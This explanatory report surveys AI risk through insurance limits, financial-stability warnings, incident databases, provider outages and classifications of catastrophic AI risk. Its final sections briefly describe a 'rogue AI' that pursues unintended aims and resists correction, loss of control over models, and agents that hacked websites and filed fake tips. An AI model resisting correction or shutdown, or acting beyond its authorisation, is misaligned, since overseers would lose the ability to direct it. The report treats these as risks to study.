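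An insurer with perfect information would charge the same basic premium to two developers whose losses up to the policy limit are equally likely, even if one could cause far larger losses beyond it. Neither a low premium nor a lack of cover shows how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The limit also applies to each policy rather than to the event, so one shared fault could still lead to payouts on many policies at once. A specialist insurer can protect itself by keeping limits low and selling few policies, but this also keeps the market small.

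Insurance can make AI safer even when payouts are capped. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers often test a model's error rate in simulations before they sell a policy, which amounts to an audit. But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little financial reason to pay for tests aimed at disasters that cost billions.

### Calls for a government backstop

Some industry officials want the US government to cover losses beyond what private insurers can pay. Congress created similar backstops for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict cover.

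CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which each operator buys private insurance, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government is the backstop. AIUC's version for AI would have about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If that fund held $20 billion, the government or the victims would bear almost $80 billion of the $100 billion catastrophe in AIUC's scenario.

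The nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, so officials can easily tell when an accident has happened. But a faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of companies in different industries. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance what kind of failure would qualify, how large the losses must be and who decides.

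The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also cites nuclear power, but he proposes making insurance compulsory for AI companies. He hopes the cost of cover and the insurers' checks would push the companies to invest more in safety. This could work for moderate harms, but compulsory cover of $50 million would have the same weakness as voluntary cover.

The insurance law specialists Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, a government backstop would never be used and so would cost nothing. But developers and insurers who expect the government to pay for the worst outcomes have less reason to prevent them. AIUC itself warns that the terrorism programme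 acts as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

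## Assessments by governments and financial authorities

In a severe crisis, governments and central banks would bear some of the losses that insurers exclude or cap. Financial authorities became much more worried about AI in 2025 and 2026. They mainly describe four ways it could cause a crisis: firms that use similar models may trade alike, many firms may depend on the same few providers, AI may speed up cyberattacks, and a fall in the prices of AI-related assets may spread through debt and investment funds. The authorities have good data on AI debt but little on how firms use AI in trading.

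### What the authorities said

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises recent analyses by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All three expect AI to improve efficiency and compliance but also to worsen existing weaknesses such as dependence on outside suppliers, correlated models and cyber risk.

In a letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August 2026, FSB chair and Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called the effect of the most advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026).

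The Bank of England itself has concentrated more on markets. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, said that risks had increased during the year. Newswav reports that it cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with large technology firms expected to raise about half of their share from outside, mostly as debt. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) said that some weaknesses had since become more pronounced and that investors were using much more borrowed money in share markets. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the committee also questioned how soon AI would raise productivity.

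In November 2026, European Central Bank Vice President Boris Vujčić pointed to cyber threats, concentrated technology providers and changes in how AI companies raise money, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

In the same month the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published a *Financial Stability Report* with a long analysis of AI debt. Schroeder reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) that 87% of the market contacts in the Federal Reserve's survey cited AI as a risk, more than cited any other risk.

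### The source of the August headline

The share of survey respondents citing AI rose from 30% to 50% in the Federal Reserve's May 2026 report. Insurance Business wrongly described this as a doubling in a story published three months later, on the day of Bailey's letter.

The survey is also small. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned 20 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in March and April, down from 23 the previous autumn, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The table's 2025 shares come from a Federal Reserve data page, and its November 2026 figures come from Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The number of contacts for spring 2025 is inferred from the published percentages, which fit a group of 22.

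| Survey | Contacts | Share citing AI | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | 9% | 2 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 30% | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 87% | 20 |

The reported increase was therefore from seven people to ten, and a slightly different choice of contacts could have produced it. The later rise to 20 is too large to explain that way.

The Federal Reserve adds that the survey does not represent its own views. The survey asked which shocks, "if realized", would do the most damage to the US financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, so the answers concern impact more than likelihood. In the spring, respondents who raised AI mentioned share prices, borrowing to build data centres and the job market. Bailey's letter was about cyberattacks, although Insurance Business presents it and the survey as the same message. Federal Reserve staff do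 support him elsewhere in the May report, in a passage on AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws.

### Firms that trade alike

Suppose 50 investment funds use the same few AI models to interpret news. A central bank makes an ambiguous statement, the models all classify it as bad for bank shares, and the funds sell within seconds. Prices fall, so other funds hit their loss limits and sell too. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described this kind of risk in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November. He also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

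In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, tested a related worry called herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded one imaginary asset. The asset's price starts at 50, and its true value is either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white if the value is probably 100 and blue if it is probably 0, which is right 70% of the time. Traders can also see earlier trades. Eight times in a round, the traders state what they would do if their signal were white and what they would do if it were blue, a computer picks one of them to trade, and the price adjusts.

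Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents and averaged the results of four models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. They ran two main versions. In the first, the market maker, who sets the price, knows that the asset's value has changed, so the price fully reflects each trade and traders do best by following their own signals. In the second, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the value has changed, so the price adjusts too slowly and herding can be profitable. They also repeated both versions with agents they had told when herding would be profitable.

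| Decision | Professionals, version 1 | AI, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | AI, version 2 | AI with guidance, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Follow the market (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Trade against the market | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
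| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Other, including errors | 8.6% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.4% |

The AI agents never herded without guidance, while the professionals did so in about 5% to 6% of decisions. (Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' herding by simulation because the 2009 study did not break it down in this way.)

The agents avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and declined to trade once, and the price was 62. One agent ignored what these trades revealed. It valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it planned to buy on white and sell on blue. If each trade reflects a signal that is right 70% of the time, each purchase multiplies the odds of the high value by 70/30 and each sale divides them by the same amount, so three more purchases than sales make the odds about 12.7 to 1. A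 white signal raises them to about 30 to 1, which makes the asset worth 97, and a blue one lowers them to 5.4 to 1, which makes it worth 84. The exact values are 96 and 83 because some traders have no information. Both are above 62, so the agent should have bought on either signal.

With guidance, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. An investment firm would probably tune its agents for profit too, but it could not tell them when herding is profitable as precisely as the experimenters did.

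Hansen and Lee then simulated markets of 100 trades. With unguided agents, prices moved quickly towards the true value even when half the traders behaved like the professionals. With guided agents, the typical market did even better, but occasionally a wrong signal set off a run of copying. At least three-quarters of these markets ended with a price within 0.13 of the true value, while the worst was wrong by 99.99. An average or typical result would hide these rare failures, which matter for financial stability.

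The results may not carry over to real markets because the experiment gives each trader a separate private signal, whereas the funds in the example above all form the same opinion from the same news. In the second version, if all the traders received a white signal, nearly all the AI agents would buy, compared with 51% to 83% of the professionals. The agents' consistency reduces herding in the experiment, but it could make them trade alike if they had the same information. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that AI could make traders' signals more similar if traders also use it to interpret news.

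The experiment also has no borrowed money, no funds that must sell and only eight trades per round. In the first version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) say they are not trying to model a realistic market. The four models are old by now, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was easily confused. It made all the outright errors when a red signal meant good news and green meant bad, a change that cut the share of rational decisions from 98.5% to 50.8% in the paper's second version. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

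Better models may not solve the problem, though. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. If this is true in markets, a regulator could not ensure variety by requiring funds to use different suppliers. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents could cause a collective failure when each tried to protect itself, as depositors do in a bank run. Rules that got enough agents to commit money early made such failures less likely. Both studies are simulations too, but they test how agents affect one another, which matters more for a crisis than whether one agent trades sensibly.

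### Dependence on a few providers

An outage at a shared cloud or model provider can cause harm even when no trading is involved, because several banks may be unable to process payments at the same time. Businesses waiting for that money cannot pay their own bills, and other banks may hold on to cash until they know who is affected. The Federal Reserve expects such disruptions to be worse when customers cannot easily switch to another service. Insurers' scenarios also begin with an outage, but insurers use them to estimate claims, while central banks are concerned with whether payments and lending continue.

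In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, also Federal Reserve staff writing in their own names, argue mathematically that adding more firms cannot remove this risk. They use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. In the earlier example of 10,000 insured firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the average loss per firm in those years is under $13,000 if the failures are independent, but $1 million if one shared model causes them all, however many firms there are.

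The paper concludes that monitoring cannot remove the remaining risk and that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance. Its argument about shared exposure is convincing, but its strongest claims about monitoring concern irreversible harm and assume that a reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time. A bank that holds large AI-initiated payments for an hour might be able to stop a harmful one. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it describes fitting them to real data as the central open problem.

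### Faster attacks on financial firms

AI could make cyberattacks on banks more frequent by helping criminals find software flaws faster than banks fix them. Bailey wrote that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of attacks. Nagaraj and Lee explain why shared systems make this worse. If an attack costs about the same to develop whether 10 or 1,000 banks use the target software, attackers stand to gain more from software that more banks use. Each bank also has too little reason to invest in protection, because much of the benefit goes to others.

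A cyberattack can become a financial crisis if customers lose confidence. If criminals lock a bank out of its account records for two days, customers who see failed payments may move their savings elsewhere, and the bank may have to sell assets quickly at a loss to pay them. In the bank runs of March 2023, people had to decide to move their money themselves. According to CNA, Barr warned that even legitimate AI agents acting for customers could speed up a run and overwhelm the usual safeguards, and that a bank might not be able to check whether a customer had authorised an agent.

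Mint reports that the share of the Federal Reserve's contacts who cited cyberattacks as a concern rose from 20% in spring 2026 to 43% in the autumn, or from about four people to about ten. This kind of survey cannot show how much AI has contributed to actual attacks.

### What happened when AI shares fell

The fourth channel starts with investors losing faith in the returns from AI. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, debt issued for advanced computing reached more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of investment-grade (safer) borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6%.

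Further exposure comes from commitments that do not yet appear as debt. Mint reports that seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not started. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* notes that the total is a maximum nominal value, and that companies generally report these obligations without discounting future payments. The total is therefore not directly comparable with ordinary debt, and actual losses could be far smaller.

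Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, as revenue. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a start-up, which borrows another $2 billion and spends it all on the chip maker's products. To reassure the lender, the chip maker guarantees that the chips can be resold for at least $1 billion. If the start-up fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer, and may also have to pay on the guarantee. Barr put such equity investments by cloud companies and chip makers at more than $100 billion.

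Losses could spread further through hedge funds, which often buy shares with borrowed money. A fund with $100 million of its own and $300 million of loans can hold $400 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $360 million, and the fund has $60 million of its own money left. To get back to holding four times its own money in shares, it must sell $120 million of them, a third of what it still holds. Those sales push prices down again and may force other funds to sell. Schroeder reports that hedge fund borrowing was at its highest level since the Federal Reserve's data began in 2013. Barr was more worried about these forced sales than about direct losses on AI debt, and he called the large banks' capital a "bulwark".

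Share price falls in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this channel. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (Xinhua, December 2026). That was only about 0.5% below its 5 November close.

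Some of the damage reached credit markets, where lenders became more reluctant to take on AI exposure and some companies shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Tighter credit could hurt smaller AI companies more than the fall in share prices, since they depend on new outside funding.

Other parts of the financial system looked calmer. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found that the extra interest investors demand on investment-grade company bonds had barely changed, and had risen slightly for riskier ones. Banks' capital was close to record levels. Funds that lend to private companies continued to limit withdrawals, but they were already under pressure for other reasons. The Federal Reserve published this assessment eight days after the worst trading day, so much of it describes conditions before the fall. However,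 Barr still described forced sales as a possibility on 16 November.

On the evidence up to early December, the fall was costly for investors and made borrowing harder for some AI companies, but it had not disrupted financial services enough to be systemic in the financial authorities' sense. A larger fall could still do so. Most funds may stay within their borrowing limits after a 12% drop but not after a 40% drop, and the first funds forced to sell would push prices down further, hurting the rest.

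### Where a national risk register puts AI

Governments also assess AI outside finance. The UK's National Risk Register rates risks on five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Planners estimate the chance that the reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible version of each event, will happen within two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The likelihood levels are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and reflects deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, among other things.

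The government includes AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks, published in 2025, instead of giving it its own place on this grid. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually weaken the country or make emergencies more likely, and the analysis does not score them in the same way.

Treating AI as an amplifier makes sense because it lets planners ask how much AI changes each existing risk. They can estimate the chance of a specific event, such as a cyberattack that stops payments for three days, but "AI" could mean anything from that attack to a wave of fake videos before an election. If they gave AI its own square on the grid, they would also count the same cyberattack twice.

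However, the grid may not show those changes. If AI raised the chance of a serious attack from 4% to 6%, the risk would move up a level, but a fourfold increase from 6% to 24% would leave it at the same level. The register also rates only reasonable worst cases, so a government could treat AI as amplifying risks throughout the register and still not consider a lasting loss of control over AI systems.

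### How much AI financial firms actually use

The authorities know more about AI-related debt than about how firms use AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial markets regulator, 75% of firms said they used AI. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named. But firms said only 2% of uses made decisions fully autonomously.

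These figures support the warnings about providers better than those about AI traders. A bank can depend on an outside model even if employees check all of its answers, but AI traders can only sell together within seconds if nobody has to approve the sales. The survey is two years old, however, and AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the current share could be much higher.

Newer figures often measure general use of AI rather than its use in financial decisions such as trading. Hansen and Lee cite a US study in which the share of workers using AI language models rose from 30% to 45% between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that share would count someone who only uses a chatbot to write emails. The FSB reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked common definitions. Until authorities know which firms use which models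 for which decisions, they cannot estimate how many firms would fail or sell at the same time.

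## What recorded incidents show

Financial authorities know little about how firms use AI, but several organisations record what has gone wrong with it. Their databases list thousands of AI incidents and hundreds of long outages at model providers. None of these events has been systemic in any of the senses described earlier. The closest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was a failure of ordinary software.

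### How incident databases are built

The AI Incident Database, run by a US non-profit group, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both group news reports into incidents. The database relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them, while the monitor searches the news automatically. The monitor records both incidents, which the OECD defines as events where AI caused actual harm, and hazards, where it could have done so. For example, *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the monitor, summarizes experts' warnings about market instability, although no accident had taken place. A chart that combines incidents and hazards can therefore rise because people are issuing more warnings.

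Other databases use court cases. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* analyses 137 AI lawsuits collected by researchers at George Washington University. Legal records name the parties and the alleged harm, but they leave out harms that never led to a lawsuit. The choice of source also affects which dangers look most common. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated recorded incidents, while lawsuits were mostly about intellectual property.

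News-based databases miss incidents that no journalist covers and over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect OpenAI's large number of users and the press attention it gets as much as the safety of its products.

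Slow harms are also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. Biased recruitment tools, one of the insurers' scenarios, are hard to record for the same reason, since each rejection looks ordinary on its own.

Incident analyses can also miss a shared cause. The main analysis in *Whose Risks Count?* links each incident to the companies that supplied and used the AI system, but not to the supplier of an underlying model. Including those suppliers did not change the paper's findings, which concern what companies disclose to investors. But identifying systemic failures requires that information, because faulty products from five companies may all run on one model.

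The number of incidents depends on whether one counts database entries or conversations. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase presumably comes from three entries that each describe many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

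Compulsory reporting could fill some of the gaps, but Mengesha and colleagues show that its scope is narrow. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and models classified as posing systemic risk, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious incidents, and New York's will do the same from 2027. CSIS wants the US government to build a national database modelled on the one for aviation safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pool public reports with their own claims and records of near misses.

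### Eling's study of four databases

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, used four incident and litigation databases in his study "Understanding AI risk". Reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Cases double in about 2.7 years at the lower rate and about 1.4 years at the higher. IT-Online quotes MIT AI Risk Initiative figures of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. This is growth of about 59% a year, near the top of Eling's range.

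Eling warns that these numbers reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, as well as the underlying risk, and says readers should not treat them as actuarial loss estimates. An actuary would also need to know how many companies were exposed and how much each incident cost. If incidents rose by 60% in a year while the use of AI doubled, incidents per use would fall by 20%. If use grew by only 30%, incidents per use would rise by 23%. Mengesha and colleagues would call the first trend "mitigating" and the second "escalating", although the incident count is the same in both cases.

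Eling found accountability problems in 95.5% of the incidents in the OECD's data and transparency problems in 82.1%. This suggests that victims often struggle to learn what happened or who is responsible, which would make claims slow and expensive. However, insurers cannot use a label that fits almost every incident to tell risky customers from safe ones.

Physical harm was more than twice as common in incidents involving systems without human oversight as in those involving fully supervised systems. Oversight may well prevent injuries, but this comparison can't prove it, because the unsupervised systems may do more dangerous work, such as driving cars rather than drafting letters. The database also records only incidents, so it doesn't show how often each kind of system injures people per task. For example, each group could have 100 incidents, with ten injuries among the unsupervised systems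 and five among the supervised ones. If the unsupervised systems did ten times as much work, they would have injured people only a fifth as often per task.

Eling considers some AI losses insurable, including operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, certain liability claims, and cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. He considers it much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little historical data. This classification is close to the four zones that Zurich developed with his university. Eling recommends narrowly defined cover, low limits, prices based on scenarios, and checks on how customers test and supervise their models.

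These checks are especially important for AI because a system can cause harm through a wrong prediction or a biased decision even when nobody has broken into it, whereas cyber losses often begin with an attacker.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update was a small data file describing suspicious behaviour. According to the company's own analysis, the file's format had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read invalid memory. Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch, and the company sent the file to customers everywhere without first trying it on a small group.

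CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, so the effects were far larger than that share suggests. Affected computers often crashed again when they restarted, and technicians had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days later.

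Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost US Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insured share was small partly because cyber policies usually start paying for lost income only after several hours, and because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves.

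Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million, while other US airlines hit by the same update recovered much sooner.

A failure at a major AI provider could have the same basic features. Many large organisations would depend on one supplier, which could change the product for all of them at once, and few would test the change before it reached their operations. The damage would also depend on whether each customer could work without the product, as it did for the airlines.

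Recovery from a simple outage would probably be faster, because most companies reach a model over the internet. The provider can restore service from its own data centres, without a technician visiting each computer. But a faulty model update like the one in the invoice scenario is less obvious than a crash. Customers might take weeks to notice it, and withdrawing it would not recover money they had already overpaid.

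### Outages at model providers

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of outages at 30 AI and computing providers from January 2025 to October 2026, using status pages, engineering reports and user reports. He merged 8,189 reports into 5,868 incidents. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot had opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage of its Kimi model.

The registry includes 709 disruptions, each lasting between one and 24 hours, to services for developers at 17 companies that build models. On average, there was more than one disruption a day, and each lasted about 3.6 hours. At least one of the 17 companies had such a disruption during 14% of all hours in the main study period. Companies rarely explain what went wrong, but 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause came from a cloud service that the model provider depended on.

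Several AI providers had disruptions on the morning of 3 September 2026. SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok went down at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had errors until 9:16 a.m. because of an unspecified infrastructure problem, and that a routing error cut some users off from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex between 7:43 and 8:17.

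These failures may have been linked. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Some users guessed that people who lost access to Grok and Claude then overloaded ChatGPT. None of the companies confirmed a common cause, and OpenAI's routing error could have been a coincidence. The evidence is better for one smaller link. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on several companies' models, blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

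The 340,000 reports in that headline went to Downdetector, a website where users report faults. They show that many people noticed the outage, but not what it cost. Such reports can also be misleading. On 1 December 2026, an OpenAI fault affected only the pages where customers check their usage, yet more than 80% of the reports at the time were about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*.

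Wu measured the effects more precisely for one group, the operators of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records each new program's release and every trade it makes. When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level that day (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). Two days later it was 66%, and the day after that it appeared to rebound. Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts than normal released programs, with an interval from almost zero to 31%.

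During outages at any of the 17 companies, the programs still carried out arbitrage, which exploits price differences between exchanges, at 99% of the normal rate. The programs have to act within milliseconds and a call to a language model takes seconds, so operators evidently use AI to write them but not to run them.

Liquidations, trades in which a program repays part of a risky loan in return for discounted collateral, did fall, to between 22% and 51% of their usual rate in the main comparisons. But liquidations depend on sudden price movements, and the timing of the drop did not match the start and end of the outages, so Wu leaves the cause unresolved.

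An outage would do more harm to a company that uses a model in its daily operations, such as to answer every customer. But Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A company that had replaced its workers would not have this protection.

### Whether any AI incident has been systemic

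No AI outage on record has disrupted financial services badly enough to be systemic in the financial authorities' sense. In the broader sense, the outage on the morning of 3 September comes closest, because problems apparently spread from two models to a product built on them. The services recovered within hours, and nobody has shown serious harm beyond them. CrowdStrike's update did far more damage, but the wider economy kept running.

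Outages fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk poorly, because a data centre failure is not a danger specific to a model's advanced capabilities. Autonomous agents that harm outsiders fit it better. Hindustan Times mentions agents that hacked into websites and one that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. The effects spread from one organisation to another, but the article does not describe harm spreading on the scale the Act requires.

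The lack of a systemic AI incident is weak evidence that the risk is low. Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years. The chance of seeing no systemic failure in that time would be 41% if the annual risk were 20%, and 99.6% if it were 0.1%. Someone who started out considering these two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 29%.

Growing adoption makes the past even less informative. If the use of AI doubles every year and the danger grows with it, the fifth year has more exposure than the first four combined (16 units against 15, counting the first year as one). Allianz's *AI Risk* warns that losses have historically lagged behind adoption and can then develop quickly. But the small losses so far are not evidence of a coming disaster, since they would also be expected if companies were managing the technology well.

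The record is most useful for judging short outages. Wu's registry lists a combined 478 disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI, and none set off a wider crisis. One OpenAI outage, on 10 June 2025, lasted more than ten hours, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*. This is a good reason to doubt that losing one provider for an afternoon would be a disaster at today's level of dependence. The record is little help in judging the loss of a provider for two weeks, or an error that thousands of companies fail to notice, because the databases have hardly any such cases.

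## How AI safety research describes routes to catastrophe

AI safety researchers have no past cases of the outcomes they fear most, so they set out the steps that could lead to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, then look for evidence that each step is possible. Some routes are sudden, such as an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design. In others, harm builds up over years through changes that may each look manageable.

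### How researchers and regulators classify the dangers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is an early classification by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It divides the risks into four groups by cause. In malicious use, someone deliberately does harm with AI. In an AI race, companies or armed forces release unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. Organizational failure covers accidents at AI developers, such as a leaked model or a skipped test. A rogue AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction.

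One disaster can have several of these causes. Suppose a company shortens its safety tests to release a model before a rival does. Its staff misconfigure a server, and a criminal group copies the model and uses it to shut down hospitals. The direct cause is malicious use, but better security or less competition might have prevented the attack. The four causes are therefore more useful for finding ways to prevent disasters than for adding up separate risks.

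Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that competition must lower standards. In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, especially if it is among the leaders. He points out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Calvin points to Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. These points are compatible, because a company may give up a few months of its lead and still refuse to stop alone.

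*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of the evidence. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and covers research published before December 2025. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They don't treat the AI race as a category, although they note that the pace of development can put speed ahead of risk management.

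Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, mainly its effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Financial authorities and the AI Act use the term differently. An AI-designed weapon, for example, can be a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use.

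Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, follow the Act's definition and cover much more. They selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories range from environmental harm and structural discrimination to governance failures and loss of control. The main sources include gaps in knowledge, difficulty in recognising harm and the unpredictable course of AI development. The review is a good guide to what academics discuss, but a category's place on the list does not indicate how likely the harm is.

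The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must assess for every model classified as posing systemic risk.

| Risk named in the Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
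| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but environmental harm, discrimination and unemployment are not among the four. One likely reason is that a developer can test before release whether a model gives useful advice about nerve agents, but cannot test its effect on unemployment.

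The Code is voluntary, and the independent experts who led the drafting explain in *AI Act Documents* that it offers one way to meet the Act's binding obligations. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories will often have to use the most advanced assessment methods available, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a risk. The Code applies to models rather than to the products that other companies build with them. The developer might therefore see only part of a harmful combination of a model, a company's data and an agent's permissions. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

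### Weapons and cyberattacks

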